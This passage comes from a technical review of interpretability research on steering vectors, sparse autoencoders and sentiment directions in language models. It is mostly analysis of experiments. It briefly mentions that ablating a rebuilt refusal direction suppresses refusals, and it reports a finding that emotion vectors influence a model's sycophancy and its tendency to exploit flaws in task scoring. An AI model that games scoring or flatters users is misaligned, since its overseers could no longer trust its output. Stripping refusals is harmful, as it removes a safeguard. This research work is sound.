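$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e,$$

which is one number. If the latents for admired performances and for "masterpiece" add the same amount to it, the component can't tell them apart. The total is then the variable that the model uses, and the division into latents is a fact about the dictionary. The first-letter experiments showed something close to this, because the model relied on the small part of the "short" latent that pointed along the probe for S. But if later layers process praise for acting and praise for plots separately, $v$ is only a summary made by whoever collected the labels.

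SAE latents also don't necessarily steer a model better than the supervised direction does. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared the difference in means with vectors built from the most selective latents of 15 SAEs, all at the same length. Only two of the 15 restored a lost output better than the difference in means did. The model was trained on astronomical data, so the result may not hold for language models, and it varied a good deal with the SAE's random starting point.

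We can't tell which account is right from the weights $\Delta_i$ or the cosine similarities, because both come from observing activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Two versions of a model's later layers could give identical outputs on every activation that ordinary prompts produce, but different outputs when someone moves an activation in a direction in which it never naturally varies. Class means, correlations and probe coefficients would be the same for both.

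The gradient $\nabla F$ supplies the missing information by measuring how an output $F$, such as the log-probability of an answer, responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Guo and colleagues tested the gradient on four model–SAE pairs by setting single latents to zero. It correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. Linear probes were right in only 17–35%, probably in part because a probe that reads only the final token predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there.

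### Tests that would separate the two accounts

One test combines the gradient with the identity. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon v$ to every activation changes the average output by approximately

$$\varepsilon\, v \cdot g = \varepsilon \Big( \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i \cdot g + \Delta_e \cdot g \Big), \qquad g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F].$$

The effect of steering therefore divides among the latents just as the vector does. A researcher could calculate each latent's share of the effect on sentiment, then do the same for something that should stay fixed, such as the topic. A confound would appear as a latent with a large $\Delta_i$ that changes the topic but hardly affects sentiment. The approximation gets worse for large edits, so she would have to confirm the main shares by steering with each part.

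That test finds confounds, but it doesn't show whether the remaining parts act as one variable. To check that, she could change the mixture while holding its total fixed. In the example with eleven perpendicular latents, lowering the strongest latent by 0.6 and raising one of the others by 1.0 leaves $v \cdot x$ unchanged, because $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3 \times 1.0$. If the model's sentiment judgement depends only on $v \cdot x$, it should stay the same. If it changes more than it does under random edits of the same size that also preserve $v \cdot x$, the model probably distinguishes between the parts or reads sentiment along a somewhat different direction.

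The sign of an edit matters in all these tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes an early version of its steering code that always pushed the matching unit towards a positive value. In one check, the unit pointed opposite to its concept, and the measured effect was exactly zero even though the unit affected the output.

A third test is to apply the direction to new cases, which can reveal a confound that isn't apparent in the original data. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model almost always answered that it followed, so it did well on some kinds of problem and failed completely on others. They computed a vector from the difference between its successes and failures. Adding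 the vector only on the kinds of problem that the model had failed raised accuracy there to 100%. But adding it on problems that the model had already solved cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector had captured the answer label instead of the logic and pushed the model to answer "contradiction" there too.

A sentiment vector could have the same fault if the model has to label each review "positive" or "negative", because the vector might encode the word the model is about to write. Swapping the meanings of the two words would reveal this. A vector for sentiment should still move the model towards a favourable judgement, which is now written "negative", while a vector for the answer word should still move it towards writing "positive".

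### Reading a vector through an SAE

Feeding $v$ into the encoder as though it were an activation gives misleading answers about the parts of $v$. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their example was a difference in means for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

The corrigibility vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's output depended mostly on its learned offsets. The most active latent had a value of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and four of the five most active latents were the same for both. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. The encoder's offsets serve to cancel components that are present in real activations whatever the text, but subtracting one class mean from the other has already removed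 those components.

The encoder also can't output negative values. Of the latents that fired on either class of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so their weights $\Delta_i$ are negative. The encoder sets these latents to zero, and it can also activate the wrong latent in their place. For example, one latent fired strongly on the negative prompts only. Another, whose direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first, rarely fired on either class but became active when the researchers encoded the vector.

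Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations of both classes and then subtracting the codes. This gives the weights in the identity, including the negative ones, but leaves out $\Delta_e$, so it can still miss a necessary part of the vector.

Other methods search the dictionary directly for a few decoder directions whose weighted sum approximates the vector. In Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, two latents were enough to rebuild a refusal direction, and ablating the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals at least as well as ablating the original. The same two latents also differed most in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts. The evidence is thin because it comes from 100 prompts and results got worse with more or fewer latents. The success may also depend on the SAE's training text, as it did for Kissane and colleagues. A similar search in two Gemma models found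 no small set of latents that reproduced steering towards sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Anger and weddings

A single latent can even steer better than the vector it came from. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, started with an anger vector for GPT-2 XL, computed by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". The most active latent on the last token of "Anger" clearly responded to anger, although it made up only 16% of the total latent activity there. Adding this latent's direction alone produced more completions with angry words than adding the full vector did, for the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. However, the vector was a fairly weak baseline because it came from a single pair of words. Averaging over many examples would have removed more of what was specific to those two words.

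The same approach did worse for weddings. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not" added. The SAE latents active on these sentences included some for wedding words, but also some for plurals, the ending "-ly" and the spaces that made the two prompts equally long. A vector made only from hand-picked latents with clear meanings steered much less well than the original.

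Conmy and Nanda also passed both sentences through the SAE and subtracted the reconstructions, which drops the error term from the identity. The resulting vector did worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. Latents that were active only on the negative sentence mattered a good deal, though the researchers couldn't explain why. They got their best result by using the SAE to find two latents for spaces and removing only those latents' directions from the original vector, instead of rebuilding it.

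In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Guang and colleagues (2025) returned to both concepts with Gemma 2 models and vectors averaged over sets of examples. They compared the difference in means with one relevant latent and with a filtered mixture of latents. To make the mixture, they computed the weights $\Delta_i$, dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens or mainly at the start of a text, and kept the largest positive and negative weights. They then used a linear model of steering effects to find a vector that should change those latents as intended. The table shows their scores for three of their nine goals. Each score is the product of success at expressing the concept and coherence. Praise is the closest of the nine goals to positive sentiment.

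| Goal | Gemma 2 model | Difference in means | One latent | Mixture of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Anger | 9B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Wedding | 2B | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Wedding | 9B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Praise | 2B | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Praise | 9B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The anger result from GPT-2 XL did not carry over, since the single anger latent steered worse than the difference in means in both models. The wedding and praise latents steered better than the difference in means. The mixture did best in five of the six rows, so a vector made from several latents usually steered better than either one latent or the unfiltered sum. Filtering alone doesn't explain the mixture's advantage, because the linear model also chose a vector for its expected effects. The praise scores are encouraging for steering with SAEs, but they don't measure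 how reliably the praise latent detects praise.

### Using SAEs to remove noise

If a supervised direction includes irrelevant parts, an SAE might help to remove them even when no single latent isolates the concept. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, kept the $k$ latents with the largest absolute differences between the classes and set the rest to zero. They then added the reconstruction error back and computed the difference in means again. By the identity, the new vector is

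$$v_k = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \Delta_i\, d_i + \Delta_e,$$

so the method simply drops the smallest terms.

The experiment covered six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts for each. With the best $k$ for each behaviour, the filtered vector steered better than the original for five of the six. Choosing $k$ after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit, though. Averaged over the six behaviours, the original vector increased the share of answers showing the behaviour by 19.7 percentage points. The filtered vector increased it by 23.3 points with 1,000 latents and by 19.0 with 5,000. Every filtered vector used at least 1,000 latents, so the improvement doesn't suggest that a few latents isolate any of the behaviours.

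A latent with a small $\Delta_i$ may still be relevant, and a large $\Delta_i$ may reflect a confound. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, therefore filtered the latents by meaning. They computed vectors for five behaviours from 50 pairs of examples each, and a language model judged each latent's relevance from its written description. Of the latents that were more active on the positive examples, an average of 104 were judged irrelevant and 7.6 relevant. These counts probably overstate the noise in the vector, because they include every latent with a positive difference, however small. With so few examples, many unrelated latents would differ slightly by chance.

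Removing the irrelevant latents raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%, or nine more successes in 250 answers. Adding relevant latents that the examples had not activated raised it to 52.8% instead, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. In these small samples, the latents missing from the vector seem to have mattered more than the irrelevant ones it included.

Filtering latents by their descriptions is risky when there is absorption. A judge looking for latents about words that start with S would probably have discarded the "short" latent.

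## Is sentiment one direction in the residual stream?

Scattering sentiment across features is a fault in an SAE only if the model itself represents sentiment along one direction. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked sentiment, in a network that generated reviews. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) points out that this finding already implied a linear representation, because a neuron is a direction along one coordinate axis. That paper is the published version of the 2023 study that found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small language models.

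### Five methods find similar directions

The researchers generated film reviews that differed in sentiment and as little else as possible. They used a template and varied only the adjective and the verb, producing reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They then recorded the residual stream at the adjective and fitted a direction in each layer, so "one direction" means one per layer.

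Of the five methods, the difference in means, a linear probe and DAS use the labels, while the first component of PCA and k-means clustering ignore them. K-means divides the activations into two groups by distance, and the line between the group centres gives the direction. The table compares all five methods. Its last two columns come from a patching test explained below.

| Method | Cosine with difference in means, GPT-2 small | Cosine with difference in means, Pythia-2.8b | Accuracy on extreme web tokens, GPT-2 small | Template reviews flipped, Pythia-1.4b | Real review phrases flipped, Pythia-1.4b |
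|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.87 | 0.86 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 1 | 1 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 0.96 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0% | 0.6% |

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. The two least similar directions, from k-means and DAS, had a cosine similarity of 0.73. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy estimates of the same direction. But every method used the same template and the same few dozen adjectives, which weakens this evidence. The adjectives differ mainly in polarity, so any method that finds the main difference between them should return much the same vector.

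Transfer to other text is a harder test. The researchers took tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and kept the 0.1% with the highest and the 0.1% with the lowest values along each direction. The sign of the value agreed with GPT-4's label for 78–89% of these tokens. In GPT-2 small, clusters fitted to adjectives also sorted unseen verbs perfectly in layers 1 to 11, but their accuracy on adverbs in a different template was only 50–84% in all but the last layer. The direction found in one kind of sentence therefore carries over only partly to others.

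### Swapping the direction between reviews

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues exchanged it between pairs of texts with opposite sentiment. If $u$ is the unit vector, $x$ the activation for one text and $x_s$ the activation for the other, the patched activation is

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u + (u \cdot x_s)\,u.$$

Everything perpendicular to $u$ stays unchanged. For natural text, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of one-sentence film reviews with human labels for every phrase. They dropped the 17% of examples that Pythia-1.4b misclassified and matched phrases of equal token length to make 460 pairs. The directions still came only from the template adjectives. Patching a single layer, the best one in each case, flipped the model's answer in 53.5% of cases with the DAS direction and 17.4% with the difference in means.

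A vector fitted to a few dozen adjectives can thus reverse the model's sentiment classification of about half of a set of real phrases, which is good evidence that the model uses something close to that vector. But DAS and the difference in means produce very similar vectors, so the gap between their results needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that DAS looks for the largest effect on the output. Let $\Delta = x_s - x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If the later layers were linear, patching along $u$ would change the output by $(g \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta)$. With $u$ along $\Delta$ this equals $g \cdot \Delta$, the effect of replacing the whole activation. The largest possible effect is

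$$\max_{\|u\|=1} (g \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|g\|\,\|\Delta\| + g \cdot \Delta\big),$$

which occurs when $u$ lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. A direction fitted by DAS can therefore have a larger effect than replacing everything. On the template reviews, it changed the logit difference (the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for the other) by 109.8%, where 100% means a complete reversal.

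If $c$ is the cosine similarity between this best direction and $\Delta$, patching along the best direction has $c^2/(2c^2 - 1)$ times the effect of patching along $\Delta$. For $c = 0.87$ the factor is about 1.5. On template reviews, the logit difference changed by 109.8% with DAS and 73.9% with the difference in means, a ratio that is also about 1.5. The approximation is too rough to expect such a close match, because the cosine similarities come from other Pythia and GPT-2 models, but it shows that a modest angle between two directions can change the effect considerably. On SST the logit difference changed by 47.0% with DAS and 27.5% with the difference in means. The gap in flips was larger because an answer flips only when the change is large enough to reverse the sign of the logit difference.

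So 53.5% probably overstates how much of the ordinary difference between favourable and hostile text lies along one direction. The DAS direction may partly follow a component that strongly affects the output but varies little with sentiment. This would be a milder form of the dormant-pathway problem that Makelov and colleagues described. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report the other methods as a check.

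When DAS fit subspaces of more than one dimension, the flip rate on SST fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. A plane can contain any line, so extra dimensions can't reduce the best achievable score on the training data. The decline on SST means that DAS used the extra dimensions to fit details of the template. The template varies little besides polarity, so DAS couldn't learn from it a second direction that matters in real reviews. The result shows that the template task needs only one dimension, but SST might need more.

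An experiment on GPT-2 small tested how much of the model's sentiment information the direction captures. The researchers traced the task in the template reviews to a circuit of nine attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching the same positions along all directions flipped 97% and reduced it by 75%. The sentiment direction alone therefore produced nearly three quarters of the full effect on logit difference. Other directions also carry some sentiment at those words, even in reviews designed to be simple.

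### Removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b reviews from SST followed by "Review Sentiment:". They kept only the reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the variation along the DAS directions at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62% and the logit difference fell by 71%. Removing random directions changed either measure by less than 1%.

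The paper's abstract reports this result as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so the model started 50 points above chance and lost 38 of them. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of above-chance accuracy.

These are large effects for one direction out of thousands. The 12 points that remain on SST show that the model has another source of information about sentiment, whether further directions, nonlinear structure or components that compensate for the damage. Tigges and colleagues mention this compensation, which they call self-repair, as a possible reason their account doesn't explain all of the model's performance.

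### What linear erasure can't show

For any two-class concept, projecting out one direction is enough to stop a linear probe at a given site, however many directions the model uses. Being able to remove a concept this way therefore doesn't show that the model represents it as one direction.

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activations of the two classes and $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. Project $v$ out of every activation:

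$$x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

The two class means differed by $v$, so after the projection they are equal. Any linear score $w \cdot x' + b$ then has the same average, $m$, in both classes. A probe normally minimises a convex loss $\ell$ such as the logistic loss, for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot x' + b,\, y) \mid y\big] \;\geq\; \ell(m, y).$$

Giving every text the constant score $m$ is therefore at least as good as using the activation, so the activation doesn't help the probe. Belrose and colleagues based their erasure method, LEACE, on this condition of equal class means. It makes the means equal using the projection that changes the activations least.

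The proof does not require the classes to correspond to anything the model represents. It holds even if one class is "texts about chess or cheese" and the other is everything else. It also applies to the previous section's sum of eleven perpendicular latents. Removing that one vector equalises the class means along all eleven decoder directions, even if the model uses the eleven as separate variables.

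A drop in the model's own accuracy is better evidence than a failed probe, but it has a related problem. The drop would be much the same whether a single later component reads the whole sum or eleven components each read one of the eleven parts linearly. In the eleven-component case, the projection makes the average input to each component the same for favourable and hostile texts, so the model would probably perform badly.

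The theorem covers only the site and the data used to compute the means. Tigges and colleagues computed their directions on template adjectives and removed them from real reviews in SST, where nothing guaranteed an effect. The drop to 62% therefore shows that the model relies on a direction shared by template adjectives and real reviews. It doesn't show whether the model treats what lies along that direction as one variable. The test proposed earlier, changing the mixture while keeping $v \cdot x$ fixed, could show that, but they did not run it.

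### A valence axis built from emotions

Two 2026 studies removed directions derived from emotions instead of sentiment labels. Their results look very different, mostly because the studies tested different things.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote roughly fifty short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. The first principal component of the nine categories' average activations is a valence axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. The labels identify emotions but not which ones are positive. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the axis ranked SST-2 sentences with an AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on sentiment labels. The AUC is the chance that a random positive sentence scores higher than a random negative one. Valence is the main difference among the nine categories, which supports the idea of a general sentiment direction.

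Radwan then removed the axis at every layer and token. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average.

However, Radwan measured the accuracy of a probe trained on the intact model's activations, not the accuracy of the model's own answers. Radwan didn't retrain the probe after the ablation, and an old probe can fail on activations that still contain the information. Suppose favourable reviews have a value of 10.5 along the axis and hostile ones 9.5, while their values along a perpendicular direction are $+1$ and $-1$. A probe that adds the two values and subtracts 10 gives scores of $+1.5$ and $-1.5$, so it classifies every review correctly. Setting the component along the axis to zero changes the scores to $-9$ and $-11$. The probe then classifies every review as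 hostile and is right half the time, although the perpendicular direction still separates the classes perfectly.

In the largest reported drop, Qwen3-8B's probe fell to 50.5%, about what a probe that always gave the same answer would score on a balanced test. A random direction is unlikely to have a large shared offset, so removing one doesn't control for this failure. Tigges and colleagues replaced the component with its average value, which keeps the offset and avoids the problem.

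Steering by adding the valence axis during generation changed the sentiment of the output in Llama and Mistral models but had no measurable effect in Qwen and Gemma models, even though ablation had its largest effects in Qwen. Oddly, Radwan removed an axis built at block 23 of Qwen3-8B, despite finding that sentiment was easiest to read at block 31. The study provides reasonable evidence that a model's activations on emotional text contain a valence direction, but rather weak evidence about how the model uses it.

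### An emotion subspace with a matched control

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used the model's choice between the words "positive" and "negative". They computed directions for eight emotions from labelled texts in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, subtracting the average of the other seven emotions from each. The eight vectors add up to zero, so they span a subspace of at most seven dimensions, which the researchers removed at one layer.

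Full removal reduced SST-2 accuracy by 1.5 points in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger. On TweetEval, a set of tweets, it reduced accuracy by 9.3 and 9.7 points, respectively. Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces reduced accuracy on the tweets by less than one point.

However, removing the emotion subspace changed the activations more than removing a random one did. Khan and colleagues measured the energy of each edit, which is the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the activation. In the two models, the energy was 4.66% and 8.10% for the emotion subspace, and 0.77% and 0.35% for a random one. They therefore scaled down the emotion removal to match the energy of the random removal on each text. With this control, removing the emotion subspace lowered performance on SST-2 by 0.66 and 0.57 points more than removing random subspaces did, and neither difference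 was significant after correction for multiple tests. On the tweets, it lowered performance by 2.39 and 1.10 points more, and both differences remained significant.

Matching the energy makes the comparison fair, but it also means that most of the emotion component stays. Removing a fraction $\beta$ of a component changes $\beta^2$ times as much energy as removing all of it. On average, then,

$$\beta \approx \sqrt{0.77/4.66} \approx 0.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta \approx \sqrt{0.35/8.10} \approx 0.21,$$

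so roughly 59% of the component stayed in the smaller model and 79% in the larger. The test measures whether a small push along emotion directions does more harm than an equal push elsewhere. A small answer doesn't mean the model could do without the whole subspace.

Even removing the subspace completely would have left much of the sentiment direction intact. The subspace contained 50% and 41% of the squared length of the SST-2 difference in means in the two models, far more than the 0.8% and 0.4% expected of random subspaces.

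| | Tigges and colleagues | Radwan | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they removed | A sentiment direction fitted by DAS | A valence axis | A seven-dimensional emotion subspace |
| Where | Every layer and token | Every layer and token | One layer, tokens of the review only |
| What they measured | The model's answer | A probe trained before the ablation | The model's answer |
| Control | A small set of random directions | Three random directions per model | 50 random subspaces, with and without equal energy |
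| Points lost on SST or SST-2 | 38 | 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 | 1.5 and 4.2 in full; 0.66 and 0.57 beyond the matched control |

The location of the edit could explain much of the gap between 38 points and 4. Khan and colleagues edited activations only at the review's tokens. If the model had already copied the sentiment to later tokens, such as those just before its answer, that copy would survive. Removing the direction at every layer and token leaves no such copy. The studies also used different models and vectors, so we can't say how much each factor contributed.

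Tigges and colleagues' ablation is the most informative of the three about how much the model depends on a sentiment direction, because they removed the direction everywhere and measured the model's answers. But their random control was not matched for energy. Removing a direction that carries real variation disturbs the model more than removing a random one, and Khan and colleagues show that this difference can be large.

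### Sentiment changes from layer to layer

The model's representation of a word's sentiment can change across layers. Tigges and colleagues found that patching with template directions worked best on SST in layers near the middle of the model, which suggests that the directions capture more than the fixed meaning of individual words. They also tested 27 phrases in which a negation reverses a word's sentiment. Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the value along the sentiment direction changed sign for 78–100% of the phrases, depending on how the direction was fitted. An SAE on an early layer would therefore have to represent the word's usual sentiment, while one on a later layer could represent its sentiment in context.

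Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, reports a similar division. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its largest effects in layers 0 to 3, and those effects varied little with the surrounding sentence. Simple negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in the last layer, 11. The method partly explains this late peak, because effects were measured with a probe on the final layer, and patching just below a probe changes its input almost directly. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the phenomena it tested, so its layer boundaries are best treated as approximate.

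*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the bolder claim that positive and negative sentiment come from different depths in the model. Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of prompts, each describing the same event with good news, bad news or no stated outcome. In one set, for example, a message about a PhD application brings an acceptance, a rejection or neither. Venkatesh then copied activations from the good-news or bad-news prompt into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer had the largest effect on the next token. The effect peaked at 14–27% of the model's depth for bad news and 53–66% for good news, in three models with up to about three billion parameters.

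If this is right, the model processes positive and negative sentiment partly separately, and a direction that works well for praise in one layer could work poorly for complaint. But the measurement may not support this conclusion. The score compared words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" with a "negative" list that included "okay", "noted" and "fine", which are closer to neutral. The paper also defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, without specifying whether the change is signed or absolute. Bad news should lower the score, so if the maximum is signed, the peak for bad news is the layer where patching lowered the score least, rather than the layer where it had the largest effect.

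The steering results in the same study also fit a shared axis fairly well. Adding the good-news direction made 92–100% of neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it made 70–84% more negative. The bad-news direction had weak effects in the two Qwen models and the reverse of the expected effect in the Llama model. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" are easier to recognise early, which would produce a difference in timing without two separate representations.

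Different models may also form the direction at different depths, so the same layer may not be the right place to look for sentiment in every model. Radwan could read valence best near the middle of most models, but only near the last layer in models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The evidence on token positions is stronger. Tigges and colleagues found that models gather the sentiment of a phrase at a later, neutral token, a pattern they call the summarisation motif. In template reviews, two attention heads in GPT-2 small write sentiment to the second occurrence of the word "movie", and later heads read it from there as well as from the adjective and verb.

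They tested the motif in Pythia-2.8b with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers replaced the value vectors, which are what an attention head copies from each token, with those from a story with the opposite preference. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't simply look elsewhere. The changes in logit difference were:

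- 38% when they changed only the words of the preference;
- 37% when they changed only the commas and full stops;
- 75% when they changed both.

Punctuation thus carried about half of the effect, and its share grew with distance. When the researchers inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the effect of the full stops rose from 0.29 to 1.15 times that of the preceding words. The experiment covered only short stories, but long reviews could depend even more on sentiment summarized at punctuation, because the verdict may come many sentences before the end.

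The same pattern appears in real reviews from SST. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered Pythia-2.8b's score by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowered the score by 18. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered it by 19. So at commas, one direction held almost all the information the model used for this task. This is some of the best evidence for a single direction, and it comes from tokens that are not sentiment words.

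The model's use of punctuation to summarise sentiment also complicates the comparison with SAEs. Averaging latent activity over all tokens of a review mixes these summaries with the words that express the opinion. Even if both positions use the same direction, an SAE may give them different latents, because activations at a comma and an adjective differ in many other ways that the SAE must reconstruct.

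### A shared direction and what surrounds it

The strongest case against a single direction comes from texts that express the same outcome in different ways. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children. The study subtracted the activation of each negative version from that of the positive version with the same event, tone and audience to get a sentiment difference, then averaged these differences in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

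The average was very stable. Its median cosine similarity with averages from unseen events was 0.953–0.975. But this shared direction held only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. The two findings are compatible, because averaging cancels whatever is specific to each pair. Suppose the shared part holds a share $s$ of the squared length and the rest is unrelated from pair to pair. The average of $n$ pairs then has a cosine similarity with the shared direction of about

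$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s + (1 - s)/n}}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and 33 pairs, this is 0.94, so a difference in means can look almost perfectly reliable while capturing only a fifth of the difference between the favourable and hostile texts in a pair.

After removing the shared direction, the researchers could still identify which tone or audience a difference came from more often than with shuffled labels, so the remainder wasn't just noise. Tone and audience each had four values, and for each factor, two dimensions captured 90–95% of the variation between the four averages.

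This could mean that the model represents formal approval and casual approval as related but distinct concepts. It could also reflect vocabulary. A formal text might replace "inadequately" with "promptly" where a casual one replaces "confusing" with "clear", so the activations would differ too. The study measured the structure of these remainders but didn't test whether the model's sentiment classification depends on them.

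Its steering experiment suggests that polarity and tone are separable. The researchers took a direction for each tone, removed the part along the shared sentiment direction, and added the remainder to a Llama model's activations as it generated text. GPT-4o judged that the outputs moved towards the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested polarity. We'd expect this if the shared direction carries polarity and the remainder mostly carries how the writer expresses it. The experiment tested only tone, in one model, with synthetic texts.

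Emotions raise a similar question, because joy, gratitude and love are all positive but differ from each other. Khan and colleagues report that Sofroniew and colleagues found vectors for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these vectors influence the model's preferences, its sycophancy and its tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Such specific vectors can coexist with a general valence vector. If each positive emotion combines a shared valence component with a component of its own, averaging over emotions leaves mainly the shared component, as it did with tones.

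Khan and colleagues tested how close that average comes to sentiment in their two Qwen models. They averaged the four positive emotion directions and subtracted the average of the four negative ones. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.04–0.23 with the difference in means for sentiment. The low values came largely from a single principal component, much like the dominant one Delisle and Tan studied, that held over 99% of the variance in neutral text. Removing it raised the similarity to 0.55–0.72.

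A probe on the eight emotion scores classified SST-2 with accuracies of 82% and 79%, compared with 89% and 91% for a probe on the full activation. The emotion subspace therefore contains much of the information about sentiment, but some useful information lies outside it. Tigges and colleagues had already suggested that their direction might be only the main component of the directions used across different sentiment tasks, and that it could be split into more specific ones.

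### A verdict for each sense of "distributed"

Sentiment is distributed across neurons, which is harmless for an SAE.

Within one layer, the evidence favours a main direction for polarity, plus smaller components. That direction transfers from template adjectives to real reviews and accounts for most, but not all, of the above-chance accuracy in Pythia-2.8b. Individual texts also differ in tone and emotion, so "mostly one direction" is a fair description of how to tell whether a review is positive, but not of everything that separates two reviews.

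Sentiment is also spread across layers, because the model revises it as it processes more context. The claim that negative sentiment peaks in earlier layers than positive sentiment needs cleaner measurement before it should influence which layer anyone uses to train an SAE. The evidence that sentiment is spread across token positions is stronger, since interventions at punctuation alone changed the model's answers in both artificial stories and real reviews.

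The language models tested have a prominent polarity direction that an SAE could learn, so a dictionary without a general sentiment latent would be missing something those models use. Experiments on the language model alone can't show whether sentiment is distributed across an SAE's latents.

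## How sentiment appears in trained sparse autoencoders

When researchers examine an SAE's code and find no good sentiment latent, there are three possible reasons, and each leaves different evidence:

- Missing: a probe can read sentiment from the activation but not from the SAE's full code, so the sentiment is in the reconstruction error.
- Split: a probe can read sentiment from the full code, but it needs several latents to do so.
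- Overlooked: a suitable latent exists, but the search method picks others.

### Four labelled concepts in artificial sentences

*From Isolation to Entanglement* reports the most controlled test. The researchers wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by choosing at random among permitted words and phrases. They used it to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. The researchers could set how often two labels occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science.

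They trained ReLU, TopK and SpaDE SAEs on these sentences, using a middle layer of Pythia-70M and of Gemma-2-2B, and also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text. For comparison, they fitted a supervised logistic regression probe to each of the eleven labels. Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own label and at chance on the labels of other concepts. In both models, a single direction therefore captures sentiment separately from the other three concepts.

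The main score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each label, the researchers picked the latent that correlated best with it on the training sentences, then averaged these latents' correlations with their labels on test sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. For the supervised comparison, they used the probe's output instead of a latent.

The probes scored far higher than any SAE on both models. Among the ordinary SAEs, TopK did well overall but less well on positive sentiment. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the artificial sentences, so training on text full of the relevant concepts didn't solve the problem. For refusal, by contrast, the choice of training text made a large difference.

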